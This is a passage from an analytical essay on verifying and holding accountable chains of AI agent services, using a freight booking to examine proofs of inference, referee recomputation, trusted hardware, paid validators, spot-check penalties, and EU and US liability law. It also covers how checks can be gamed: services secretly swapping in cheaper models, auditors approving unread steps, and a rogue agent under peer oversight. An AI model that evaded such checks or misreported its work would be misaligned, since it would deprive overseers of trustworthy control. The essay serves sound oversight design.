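Some online systems check that each voter is a different human, but this approach doesn't carry over to agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that an agent has no body to tie an identity to, and that anyone can copy its abilities for almost nothing. Xiong and colleagues suggest limiting the influence of each principal (the person or firm behind the agents) instead of each account.

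Someone then has to find out who the principals are. Agent cards on web domains identify them only weakly, because one firm can buy many domains. A freight exchange could do better by verifying companies and giving each one vote. It would be a central authority in Douceur's sense, but not a coordinator, because it would leave the bookings to its members. It would also have to check who owns each company, because a carrier could set up ten subsidiaries to get ten votes.

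## Whether the work of an unknown service can be checked

A freight exchange that verifies companies can tell the importer who runs a customs service, but not whether the service did its work properly. A2A's "completed" status doesn't show whether it did, either.

The importer might want to verify that the promised model ran, that its answer is right, or that the whole booking satisfies a stated property, such as a limit on total spending. Verifying one of these doesn't verify the others. The customs firm might run the model it promised and still get the wrong code, such as the one for unpowered hand tools. It might secretly run a cheaper model and get the right code by luck. Or all five services might run the promised models and answer correctly, but together charge $14,000 when the limit is $10,000.

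| What the importer verifies | Methods | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The promised model ran | Cryptographic proofs, recomputation, trusted hardware | The model's answer |
| The answer is right | Paid validators, auditors, spot checks | The way the answers fit together |
| The booking keeps a stated property | Checks on the workflow and on each step | Anything the property leaves out |

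### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A firm that sells inference (running a trained model on an input) can save money by secretly using a smaller model than it advertises. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how a zero-knowledge proof can rule this out without revealing the model.

The provider first commits to its model by publishing a short fingerprint of the model's parameters, so it can't change them later without causing a mismatch. When a request arrives, the provider runs the model and expresses every calculation as equations between whole numbers. It then produces a proof that the intermediate values satisfy the equations and that the parameters match the fingerprint. Anyone can check the proof in milliseconds to seconds.

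Most of the work in a language model consists of very long sums, and a method called sumcheck lets the client check a sum without redoing it. Suppose the provider has to add 3, 1, 4 and 2, which make 10, but claims 11. It splits the numbers into two pairs, which add up to 4 and 6, and has to send the client a straight line that passes through those two values at x = 0 and x = 1. The true line is 4 + 2x. To support the false total of 11, the provider must send a different line, such as 4 + 3x. The client then picks a random x, say 50, where the false line gives 154 and the true line gives 104. Two different lines cross at most once, so if the client picks from an enormous range, the provider almost certainly has another false number to defend. The next round repeats this with half as many numbers. After 30 rounds, a sum of about a billion numbers has shrunk to a single value that the client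 can check against the fingerprint. (Sums of products need curves instead of lines, but the principle is the same.)

The provider does most of the computation, because it has to account for every intermediate value using arithmetic that AI chips aren't designed for. A system called zkLLM took about 13 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over a prompt of 2,048 tokens. A model needs a further pass for each token it writes, and *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer this way would take 18 days.

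Newer systems prove a whole answer at once. Xia and colleagues list one that proves up to 174 tokens a minute, though with a tiny model. They also list a report by the company Attestable of 53 tokens a second with a 31-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 2,000 tokens would take 38 seconds. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the systems differ in hardware and level of security. But if Attestable's figure holds for other models, the time needed will no longer rule out proving an answer as short as a tariff code.

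A client can also accept a weaker guarantee. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values but reveals only those along a path through the neural network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove inference with a 7-billion-parameter model. A provider that altered a calculation outside the path could escape that check.

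Even a full proof links the answer only to a model's fingerprint and does not establish the model's reputation. In *NanoZK* (2026), the client compares this fingerprint with the model's announced identity, but somebody still has to announce that identity and test the model. A proof also covers only the calculation from input to output. If the customs agent gave its model a result from an outdated tariff database, the proof would still be valid, but the tariff code might be wrong.

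### Recomputation with a referee

A client can also have two providers do the same job and compare their outputs. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) shows how a client with little computing power can find out which provider is wrong when the outputs differ.

Two providers receive the same model and input. If their outputs match, the client accepts the result. If not, each provider sends fingerprints of its intermediate results, and a referee looks for the earliest operation at which they diverge. The providers agreed on everything that went into that operation, so the referee can redo just that operation to see who made the error. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, so the client can be the referee. The method gives the right output if at least one provider is honest, whereas a majority vote requires more than half to be honest.

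Comparing two providers' results works only if honest providers always get identical results, which ordinary computers don't guarantee. A typical computer adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gets either 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which two it adds first, and different chips add in different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order. It adds about 60% to the cost of inference with a small Llama model, so running the same job on two providers costs about 3.2 times as much as one ordinary run. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids rounding differences by using whole numbers, and got identical results on two families of processor. *TAO* (2025) instead tolerates small differences and has an adjudicator settle larger ones. The adjudicator is called a coordinator and to some extent acts as one, since it can overrule a provider.

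Both providers and the referee need access to the model, which is a drawback for freight. This is no problem for an open-weight model on rented computers, but a customs firm whose model is its main asset won't give it to a competitor just to have its work checked. The method also fails if both providers secretly have the same owner, since they can return the same false output without starting a dispute.

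### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator can't read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how one works on recent AI chips. The main processor loads the service into encrypted memory, takes a fingerprint of the software and signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The graphics chip that runs the model also produces a signed report. A remote customer can check both the fingerprint and the report before sending the service any data.

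This reduces performance only slightly. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) measured a 4% to 8% drop in throughput on an NVIDIA H100 chip in *Confidential LLM Inference*. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion.

According to the same survey, designers have kept the overhead low even when this weakens protection against physical attacks. This is a serious weakness when the customs firm keeps the machine in its own building, because the importer is relying on the hardware to prevent tampering by someone who can open the case. It matters less if the firm rents from a large cloud company, since an attacker would need that company's help. A flaw in one manufacturer's chips could also undermine the reports of every service that uses them.

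| Method | Extra cost | What the customer relies on | Can the model stay secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | Very high in most systems, but falling | Cryptography and a known fingerprint | Yes |
| Recomputation with a referee | Two to three times the total cost | At least one honest provider | Not from the other provider or the referee |
| Trusted hardware | Under 10% | The chip's manufacturer, and nobody tampering with the machine | Yes |

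### Validators who are paid to score answers

The importer can't use any of those methods to check whether a code is right. Bittensor, one of the token networks described earlier, pays people to judge quality instead. According to Mafrur, it consists of subnets, each for a particular task such as language processing or image classification. The operators of AI models, known as miners, answer requests. Validators score the answers for relevance and quality, and the network pays miners in its own token, TAO, based on the scores.

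Somebody then has to check the validators. An obvious method is to pay validators more when their scores are close to everyone else's, but this gives them a reason to copy. Suppose a validator earns $10 a day for scores near the consensus, and testing the miners costs it $4. It keeps $6 if it does the tests and $10 if it copies published scores. If nine validators out of ten copy, the ten matching scores reflect only one validator's tests.

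The network could hide all scores until everyone has submitted theirs. A lazy validator could still submit yesterday's consensus, which will be nearly right as long as the miners' quality changes slowly. Copied scores would be wrong on the day a miner got much worse, when honest testing would be most useful.

### How TRUST audits reasoning

The TRUST framework, which Huang and colleagues set out in April 2026, checks the reasoning behind an answer as well as the answer. In their example, two models calculate a patient's stroke risk. Both get the correct score of 2, but one confuses the patient's age with his weight and skips a rule. Someone who looked only at the score would approve both models, but the flawed one might fail on the next patient.

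TRUST splits a model's written reasoning into pieces, from the overall goal down to single calculations, and sends each piece to a suitable type of auditor.

| Auditor | Typical work | Assumed error rate | Cost per check | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program | Calculations, code, formats | 0% | $0.001 to $0.01 | Under 0.1 seconds |
| Language model | Ordinary steps in reasoning | 5% | $0.01 to $0.10 | 1 to 5 seconds |
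| Human expert | Difficult or high-stakes steps | 30% | $1 to $10 | Minutes to hours |

Auditors deposit tokens as a stake, and a random draw that favours larger stakes selects the panel, so concentrated ownership would weaken it. To prevent copying, each auditor first publishes a scrambled version of its vote, then reveals the vote once all the others have done the same. A piece passes if auditors holding at least 66% of the panel's stake approve it. Auditors who vote against the consensus may lose part of their stake. Each auditor sees only a few pieces, which protects the model's owner, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that errors spread over several pieces may go undetected.

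TRUST's reported gains in accuracy are small. In an October 2025 paper, Huang and colleagues tested it on 200 examples with known verdicts. It was right on 72.4%, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote of language models and 67.7% for the best single model. After the researchers reversed 20% of the votes, TRUST scored 63.4% and the majority vote 61.4%, a gap smaller than the variation in TRUST's results. In another test, TRUST scored only 34.1%, while one model alone scored 60.9% despite strongly favouring its own reasoning. A study with people was more encouraging, but it involved just 15 doctoral students and ten school-level maths problems.

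The April paper also reports a test in which agents needed the network's approval before sensitive actions such as payments. Harmful actions fell from 8.2% to 0.4%, and the average delay was 0.34 seconds. A full audit without humans takes about 7.5 seconds, so most actions presumably didn't get one.

One of the paper's examples is much too optimistic. It considers a panel of five human experts, four of whom must vote correctly. Each expert has a 10% chance of being malicious and otherwise errs 30% of the time, so each votes correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Huang and colleagues say that such a panel passes about 85% of sound steps. By their own formula, the figure is

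5 × 0.63⁴ × 0.37 + 0.63⁵ ≈ 0.39.

The panel would therefore reject most sound reasoning. It would approve only about 7% of flawed steps, so it is strict rather than accurate.

The payments can also reward auditors for approving steps they haven't read. Huang and colleagues prove that honest auditors profit while malicious ones lose money, but their proof covers only malicious auditors who vote wrongly every time. A lazy auditor who approves everything does much better. In their example, a correct vote earns 6 units and a wrong one loses 8 units at most half the time. An honest human who errs 30% of the time earns at least 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 8 × 0.5 = 3.0 units per vote on average. If 80% of steps are sound and the consensus is always right, an auditor who approves everything earns at least 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 8 × 0.5 = 4.0 units per vote on average.

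To address this danger, the October paper proposes planting steps with known errors. On these numbers, at least one step in eight would need a planted error for honest work to pay as well as approving everything, even if honest work took no effort. Planted errors also have a right verdict that doesn't depend on what other auditors think. On all other steps, auditors are marked correct for agreeing with the consensus, so an expert who alone notices the drills' lithium batteries could lose money despite being right.

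### The economics of spot checks

Checking every job is expensive, so an importer might audit a random sample and penalise any service it catches cheating. Let g be what a service gains by cheating on one job, a the share of jobs the importer audits, and d the chance that an audit catches a cheat. If a service that gets caught loses its gain and pays a penalty P, cheating loses money on average when

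adP > (1 − ad)g.

Suppose cheating gains 1 unit if it goes undetected, the importer audits 5% of jobs, and an audit catches 80% of cheats. The chance of getting caught is then 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. To make cheating unprofitable on average, the penalty P must satisfy 0.04P > 0.96, so it must exceed 24 units.

| Share of jobs audited | Chance of getting caught | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 124 units |
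| 5% | 4% | 24 units |
| 20% | 16% | 5.25 units |
| 50% | 40% | 1.5 units |

If a customs service saves $2 by guessing a code instead of checking it, and 5% of jobs are audited, the penalty must exceed $48 to deter guessing, so a modest deposit seems enough.

The calculation assumes that audits never condemn honest work. If they do so with probability f, an honest service also expects to pay penalties, and the condition becomes

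P > (1 − ad)g / (a(d − f)).

The penalty must exceed about 27 units when f is 10% and 96 units when f is 60%. No penalty works when f reaches 80%, because an audit then condemns honest and dishonest services equally often. Customs brokers might well disagree about how to classify a kit that contains a drill, spare batteries and some hand tools. Raising the penalty in such cases mostly punishes services for disagreeing with the auditor, and careful firms may leave the network.

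Another weakness is that the penalty depends on what the service gains, not on what the importer loses. If a wrong code costs the importer $400, a $48 deposit deters guessing but covers only 12% of the loss. If undeclared batteries start a fire at sea, the deposit covers almost none of the loss. A service may also gain much more than the work it saves. Deterring a rival that would make $100,000 by delaying the drills would take a penalty above $2.4 million, which is more than a small firm could pay.

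A service that cheats on 100 jobs before the first audit results arrive gains about $192 on average but can lose only its $48 deposit. The deposit therefore has to grow with the number of jobs awaiting an audit.

### Checking a workflow before it runs

A set of services can also fail because they are badly connected. In *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks*, Flandre, Nwala and Giabbanelli (2026) cite an analysis of 1,642 agent-system runs, which attributed 44.2% of problems to poor design, such as ambiguous roles or workflows. They check for such flaws before any agent starts work.

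The method needs a description of the whole workflow: the agents and what each remembers, the types of message they exchange, the kinds of work they do, the order of the steps and the safeguards. Software then checks the description against twelve rules about how these parts may fit together. For example, two agents that negotiate must have a mediator or a rule for reaching a decision.

Flandre and colleagues use examples from social media and Wikipedia. In one flawed workflow, several reports about a single post each lower the author's trust score, so the author is punished repeatedly for the same offence. In another, a banned user has a right to appeal but can no longer write on the page where appeals take place. These flaws could occur even if each agent did its own job perfectly. The checker reliably found violations in 48 flawed workflows and in 168 variants with a different structure,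 such as a task split between two agents.

Few developers have such a tool. Flandre and colleagues compared ten commercial platforms on whether they check that connections fit, that agents behave as specified, and that several agents can work together without problems such as deadlock. No platform made all three checks before a workflow ran, and four made none.

In the coordinated Hamburg booking, a checker could confirm that every path to payment passes through insurance, but not that the insurance certificate describes the right goods. The coordinator-free version has no complete workflow to check beforehand, because the routing service chooses an insurer only after the booking has begun.

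### Combining guarantees while the services run

*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) proposes checking each step just before it takes effect. The proof-checking program Lean has verified a proof of the basic theorem. The distributed version, in which separate copies of Lean would check different parts of a network, is still only a proposal.

Each component in the scheme has a condition that must always hold, a rule for how it may change in one step, and a vote on every proposed joint step. It can also make private changes between joint steps. Gopinath calls a component faithful if it votes only for changes that obey its rule and preserve its condition, and its private changes also preserve the condition. A "parent" connects several components and allows a joint step only if all of them vote for it and the step satisfies the parent's own rules about the combination.

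According to the theorem, the whole system meets its specification if every component is faithful and meets its own specification, and if the parents' rules are strong enough to connect them. A parent can be a component of a larger system, so nobody needs to examine every part at once.

Suppose the importer's limit for the drills is $10,000, with up to $7,000 for carriage, $500 for insurance and $2,500 for duty. If each component stays within its limit, the total can't exceed $10,000, and the parent doesn't need information about how the insurer sets its price. A rule that payment must wait until the insurance is in force involves two components, so the parent has to check it.

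A system that refused every booking would also stay within the limit. Gopinath therefore wants a specification to say what the system must be able to do as well as what it may do:

required behaviour ⊆ possible behaviour ⊆ permitted behaviour.

Anything required must be possible, and anything possible must be permitted. Meeting these conditions still doesn't guarantee that a booking finishes on time. Every component has to vote for a joint step, so one insurer that goes offline can hold up the rest. The scheme therefore gives up some reliability in exchange for control.

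It is harder to show that a language model is faithful. A simple program placed around the payment agent can block any transfer above a limit, whatever the model outputs, but no such program can ensure that a tariff code is right unless it already has the right code. Guarantees of this kind therefore work much better for limits, permissions and the order of steps than for judgement. Someone would also have to prove that the real software, and its effects outside the computer, match the mathematical model.

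### When a supplier changes its model

If the customs firm replaces its model overnight but keeps the same address and agent card, the importer's spending limit still holds, because the program that enforces it doesn't depend on the model. But anything the importer learned by testing the old model may no longer apply, including its error rate, the scores validators gave it, and whether it tends to fail on the same cargoes as the backup.

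A caller that receives proofs or hardware reports can detect the new model because its fingerprint will be different, but the fingerprint won't show whether the model is better or worse. Without a fingerprint, the caller may not detect the change until it starts receiving wrong codes. A referee may also be unable to settle a dispute about last week's shipment if the firm has deleted the old model.

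Gopinath proposes attaching a version to each certificate, covering the component, the assumptions behind its guarantee, and what it must and may do. Before a new version takes over, someone has to show that it can continue from the current state, that its assumptions are compatible with those of the other components, and that it will honour existing commitments. If the old customs agent promised to recheck the code before the ship sailed, the new one has to do so too. Gopinath adds that recording a change doesn't prove it was safe. If a supplier changes its model without notice, nobody knows that the proof needs redoing.

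### What a coordinator could check

A coordinator has the clearest advantage in checking how the parts fit together.

| Check | Importer's agent as coordinator | Chain without a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| The promised model ran | Can demand a proof from each service it hires | Each service can demand one from its neighbour and pass it on |
| The answer is right | Can buy a second answer or audit at random | The service that placed the order decides, though the importer may bear the loss |
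| The workflow is sound | Can check the plan before work begins | No complete plan exists beforehand |
| The tariff code and insurance certificate describe the same goods | Has both documents | Only the insurer has both |

The difference is small for cryptographic proofs. The customs service can attach a proof to its code, and the routing service can forward both to Hamburg. The importer can check the proof without trusting the routing service, provided the importer knows the right fingerprint and the request the model received.

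Without a coordinator, the importer can still check some properties of the whole booking by splitting them into local checks in advance. The importer could issue a signed budget of $10,000 from which each service deducts its charge before passing the rest along. The payment service could refuse to release money until it receives a signed insurance certificate. This works for problems the importer foresees and for rules every service in the chain agrees to apply. A coordinator can add a check during the booking, for example by asking for the battery specification if the tariff code looks odd.

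But a coordinator can't inspect a sixth firm that the customs service secretly hired, and it can't notice an unannounced change of model unless it asks for fingerprints. It also can't determine which of two experts is right about a disputed code, so it can only choose one answer and accept the risk that customs officials will disagree.

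## Who answers when a composite system does harm

Suppose the customs officials do disagree with the code. In the version of the Hamburg booking without a coordinator, the customs classification service chose the code for unpowered hand tools, and the routing, insurance and payment services all relied on it. An officer opens a crate, finds undeclared lithium batteries and seizes all 2,000 drills, which cost the importer $90,000.

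### What each firm knew, could have checked and had promised

The firms might plausibly have been in these positions:

| Firm | What it knew | What it could have checked | What it had promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs classification | A description that didn't mention batteries | Whether the drills ship with batteries | A code, with liability capped at its $3 fee |
| Routing | The description and the code | Whether a second service gives the same code | A sailing that arrives by the end of March |
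| Insurance | The code, and a packing list that included batteries | Whether the two describe the same goods | To pay for theft and damage, but not seizure |
| Payment | The sum due and the insurance certificate | Whether the certificate is genuine | To transfer the money |
| Quotes | The order and the spending limit | Which firms the routing service hired | Carrier prices, and a firm to arrange the rest |
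| Importer | The order and the final confirmation | The code, before declaring the goods | An accurate declaration to the customs authority |

The customs firm made the error and could have avoided it by asking one question, but it owes at most $3. The insurer had the documents that would have exposed the error but had never agreed to compare them. The importer promised the authority an accurate declaration, though it had less information than the customs firm or the insurer.

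In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computing in 1996 and added other obstacles to accountability, including treating bugs as inevitable and selling software while disclaiming liability for it. The customs firm's $3 cap is one such disclaimer.

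Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh extended the argument in 2023 to algorithmic supply chains, in which data flows link several firms' systems. They use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit on how far along the chain a firm can see. In the Hamburg booking, the importer can see no further than the quotes service.

Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, describe failures of this kind as "everyone's and no one's". They also object to explaining a failure by calling the system autonomous, because people chose its objectives, its permissions and where to deploy it. Their objection is a good reason to reject "the agent did it", but it doesn't establish which firm should pay, because people at all six firms made such choices.

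### A theorem about sharing out responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that in some systems no division of responsibility can be fair and complete. They use Cobbe and colleagues' phrase in a different sense, for a numerical threshold of autonomy. Their model gives each person and each AI agent a share of responsibility for an outcome, subject to four conditions:

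- *Attributability.* Only those who affected the outcome get a share.
- *Foreseeability.* Nobody's share exceeds the probability that they could have given the outcome when they acted.
- *Non-vacuity.* At least one share is larger than some minimum, so that responsibility isn't spread too thinly to matter.
- *Completeness.* The shares add up to 100%.

The theorem applies to systems with a feedback loop that includes both people and AI agents. It assumes that the feedback settles down instead of growing without limit, and that each agent partly follows human wishes and partly acts on its own policy.

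Tibebu and Shemtaga score an agent's autonomy by multiplying the share of its actions that its supervisor wouldn't approve by the share of the information in its beliefs that the supervisor can't infer. An agent with shares of 0.8 and 0.75 scores 0.6. Λ is the lowest score among the AI agents in such loops, and n is the number of members in the smallest loop.

They argue that some outcomes depend only on the loop's members, and that no member can foresee these outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the foreseeability condition, no member's share can exceed 1 − Λ either, so all the shares together come to at most n(1 − Λ). Completeness requires them to add up to 1, which is impossible when

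Λ > 1 − 1/n.

For example, a clerk in Hamburg, a quotes agent and a routing agent might keep adjusting to one another's decisions. This loop has three members, so its threshold is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, each member can bear at most 30% of the responsibility. Together they can bear at most 90%, so at least 10% belongs to nobody. According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, audits and greater transparency can't remove this shortfall unless they also make the agents less autonomous.

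### Whether the theorem describes real networks

The theorem does not cover many of the networks that raise the problem of many hands. In the coordinator-free Hamburg booking, a person gives the order and the firms' agents do the rest. If nobody in Hamburg responds to what the agents do, no loop includes a person. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that systems without such a loop remain governable at any level of autonomy. The theorem would therefore apply to the booking only if the importer put a clerk back into the process.

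At Λ = 0.7, three firms in the loop can bear at most 90% of the responsibility, but four can bear up to 120%, so adding a fourth would remove the shortfall. This is odd because the problem of many hands usually gets worse as more firms take part.

The foreseeability condition is much stricter than ordinary ideas of responsibility. If a driver runs a red light, knowing that this carries a 5% risk of a crash, and then hits a parked car, the driver can bear only 5% of the responsibility under this condition. Nobody is left to bear the other 95%, even though the case involves no AI or feedback loop. Courts usually ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the risk, even if a crash was unlikely.

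The proof also has a gap. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that members of a loop lack much of the information about what an AI agent will do, and infer that no member can give the outcome a high probability. But if the only possible outcomes are that officers seize the drills or that they don't, anyone outside the loop who can't affect one can't affect the other, so the argument applies to both. At Λ = 0.7, it would limit each probability to 30%, although the two must add up to 100%.

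Tibebu and Shemtaga simulated 3,000 systems and confirmed that their formulas behave as stated. They acknowledge that the simulations don't test whether the model fits real deployments, and nobody has yet measured Λ in one. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that any real network is beyond accountability. Its four conditions are still useful because they show what a legal rule has to give up.

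Strict liability, which makes a party pay for harm without proof of fault, removes the foreseeability condition. A legislature could require the customs firm to pay whenever its wrong code led to a seizure, whether or not the firm could have predicted it. The other three conditions would hold, because the firm affected the outcome and would bear 100% of the responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that full responsibility is possible in highly autonomous systems if the rules stop requiring both foresight and a causal contribution, but strict liability needs to drop only the foresight requirement.

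Dropping both would be worse, since someone who had no effect on the outcome could get the blame. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) warns of a similar risk when a company names one employee as the "owner" of an AI agent. Its title is a phrase the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used for people who absorb the blame when an automated system fails. The clerk in Hamburg would be convenient to blame for approving the booking, despite being unable to inspect it and having little power to stop it.

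Strict liability can also make a service much more expensive. If one code in 1,000 leads to a $90,000 loss, the customs firm has to collect an average of $90 per code on top of its $3 fee to cover claims. If it reduces such errors to one in 100,000, the added cost is 90 cents. The rule rewards accuracy, but it could drive out services whose errors are rare and very expensive. It also works poorly when two services interpret "deadline" differently, because both contributed to the delay and neither was defective on its own.

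### Dividing control so that someone could have prevented the harm

Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, base responsibility on power instead of foresight. An agent is responsible for a harm if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. A system has peer k-oversight if every harmful outcome has at least k responsible agents.

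In the first example, three factories must each dump waste in one of three lakes. Factory 1 can use lake A or B, factory 2 can use B or C, and factory 3 can use A or C. If two factories use the same lake, its fish die. The factories choose in order, and each can see the earlier choices.

| Factories 1 and 2 choose | Factory 3's options | Who is responsible if fish die |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | C saves all the fish, A doesn't | Factory 3 |
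| A, then C | Both kill fish | Nobody |
| B, then B | Both kill fish | Nobody |
| B, then C | A saves all the fish, C doesn't | Factory 3 |

In the second row, factory 3 had no way to save the fish. Factory 2 could have chosen B, but factory 3 might then have chosen A, so factory 2 couldn't guarantee that the fish would survive, and neither could factory 1. Six of the eight possible sequences kill fish, and nobody is responsible for four of them.

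Putting factories 2 and 3 under one company closes this gap, because the company can always use the two lakes that factory 1 didn't. Combining factories 1 and 2 doesn't close it, because factory 3 still chooses last and can pick a lake that already has waste in it. So the number of firms matters less than which decisions each firm controls.

The second example has six factories. Factories 4, 5 and 6 have the same choices as 1, 2 and 3, and it now takes four loads of waste to kill the fish in a lake. One AI agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three. The first agent can put one load in each lake. Only two of the second agent's factories can reach any one lake, so no lake gets more than three loads, whatever the second agent does. The second agent can protect the lakes in the same way. If fish die, both agents could have prevented it, so the system has two-oversight.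 One rogue agent can't kill any fish as long as the other follows its safe strategy.

Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of control achieves k-oversight, a division among only k agents achieves it too. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds such a division or shows that none exists. In the three-factory example, no division achieves two-oversight.

A freight exchange could use this idea by requiring two firms to approve each tariff code before anyone declares it. Either firm could hold back the shipment, so both would be responsible if a wrong code went through. But if a late delivery also counts as harm, holding back the shipment no longer guarantees a harmless outcome, and neither firm would be responsible in Mohsen and Naumov's sense.

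The definition doesn't require an agent to know which choice is safe. A firm that could have blocked every shipment counts as responsible even if it had no way to tell a right code from a wrong one. Two firms that rent the same model would also count as two overseers, although both might approve the same wrong code. The method works best for simple limits, such as a spending cap, where each overseer can easily tell whether an action is safe.

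The definition also gives a strange result for voting. Suppose three customs services vote at the same time and all return the wrong code. No single service could have changed the majority, so under it none of them is responsible. Mohsen and Naumov raise a similar case and point to best-effort responsibility, under which everyone who failed to cast the better vote is to blame. That concept doesn't fit their model, in which agents act in sequence.

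The algorithm needs a map of all the decisions and someone with the authority to reassign them. A company can provide both for its own agents, and a freight exchange might for its members, but nobody can for firms that find one another on the open web.

### The law in December 2026

The drills' importer would meet customs law first. Under the EU's Union Customs Code, whoever lodges a customs declaration is responsible for its accuracy. The importer therefore answers to the authorities for the wrong code, even though another firm's AI chose it. Other rules determine whether the importer can recover the loss:

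| Rule | Who answers | What it does for the importer |
|---|---|---|
| EU customs law | Whoever lodges the declaration | Makes the importer answer to the authorities |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of defective products, including software | Nothing, because the loss is a company's |
| EU AI Act, Article 25 | The provider of a high-risk system | Probably nothing, even once it applies |
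| Contracts | Each firm, to its direct customer | Gives a claim against the quotes firm, up to any cap |

The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software, including AI, as a product and imposes strict liability, so claimants don't have to prove fault. If several firms are liable for the same damage, a claimant can recover the whole amount from any of them. The directive covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, and a directive from 1985 still governs older ones.

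But the directive compensates only natural persons, for harms such as injury and damage to private property, so it doesn't cover a company's seized stock. If the undeclared batteries caught fire and injured a dock worker, the worker might have a claim. Even then, information is not a product under the directive's preamble, so a court might have to decide whether a wrong tariff code comes from defective software or is merely wrong information.

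The AI Act regulates firms but doesn't compensate the people they harm. Its Article 25 covers the value chain, meaning the firms that supply, modify and use an AI system. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the legal duties of a high-risk system's provider if it rebrands the system, substantially modifies it, or changes its purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Article 25 also requires providers and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs.

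These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation signed on 8 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which include Article 25. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the sensitive purposes the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The previous general date was 2 August 2026.

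The regulation attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act*, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU mainly gained time. The delay may not matter much for freight, because classifying a shipment of drills isn't among the listed purposes.

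The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but has since withdrawn it, as Medsker and Virmani note.

American law depends more on courts, which decide case by case. US customs law requires the importer of record to use reasonable care in classifying goods, so the importer might have to show that it was reasonable to trust a code from a service it had never heard of. Companies that make agents may find it easier to avoid liability for what the agents do. *The Perp Walk* (Neely, 2026) describes an appeals ruling in *Amazon v Perplexity*, a dispute over an AI shopping agent. The court treated the customer, rather than the agent's provider, as the party accessing Amazon's site. The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction and one type of computer-access claim, so it doesn't establish that customers are liable for everything their agents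 do.

An AI agent can't be the defendant. Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026) summarises an article by Adrian McCullagh on the common law of the United States, Britain and Australia. McCullagh argues that "AI agent" is a technological label with no legal force, because an AI system has no legal personality and can't give legal assent, hold property or bear responsibility.

### When no firm assembled the system

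A company that puts its own name on a finished booking system is an obvious party to sue, but a booking made without a coordinator has no such company, because each firm provides only its own service. Article 25 of the EU AI Act wouldn't fill this gap even if the services were high-risk, because a firm doesn't rebrand, modify or repurpose another firm's system just by sending it a request.

The importer is therefore likely to bear most of the loss. Its contract is with the quotes firm, which contracts with the routing firm, which contracts with the customs firm. If the quotes firm's terms cap its liability at $500, the importer can recover at most $500 of its $90,000 under that contract, and the quotes firm can try to recover that sum from the routing firm. The importer could try to sue the customs firm directly for negligence, but many legal systems restrict such claims when the loss is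 purely financial. A firm that rents its model adds another contract to the chain. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) describes the gaps in liability as especially serious for the developers of AI models.

Splitting the loss fairly wouldn't necessarily help the importer. If a court would hold four firms equally responsible, each owing $22,500, and suing each firm separately cost $25,000, the importer would lose money on every lawsuit. If the law instead let the importer recover the full $90,000 from any one firm, a single lawsuit would leave it with $65,000, and the firm that paid could then pursue the other three. This doctrine, called joint and several liability, is fairer to the victim but hard on whichever firm has the most money. Tibebu and Shemtaga also cite it as a precedent for sharing responsibility in highly autonomous systems.

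A freight exchange could achieve much the same through its membership contract. It might require members to pay into a fund that compensates importers before the exchange works out which firm was at fault. The importer would then need to prove only that a member's service caused the loss. Careful members would partly subsidise careless ones unless the exchange charged more to firms with worse records. On the open web, where no contract binds all the firms, an importer can protect itself only by insuring its own cargo against seizure or by refusing to use services that cap their liability.

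### Whether a network of agents could itself be liable

Another possibility is to hold the network itself responsible. The philosopher Christian List helped develop the theory of group agency, which treats some organisations as agents in their own right. He told Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, that to count as an agent, a system must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to act on its environment in pursuit of them. A suitably organised company qualifies, unlike a crowd moving through a public square.

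List sees a parallel between companies and AI systems. When a company does harm, it can be hard to trace the harm to any particular employee or director, and the law partly solves this by letting courts hold the company liable. A similar approach might fill the gap when nobody can trace a harm from AI to a particular person. But List also asks how anyone would punish an AI system, since it may have no assets for a court to take, unlike a company.

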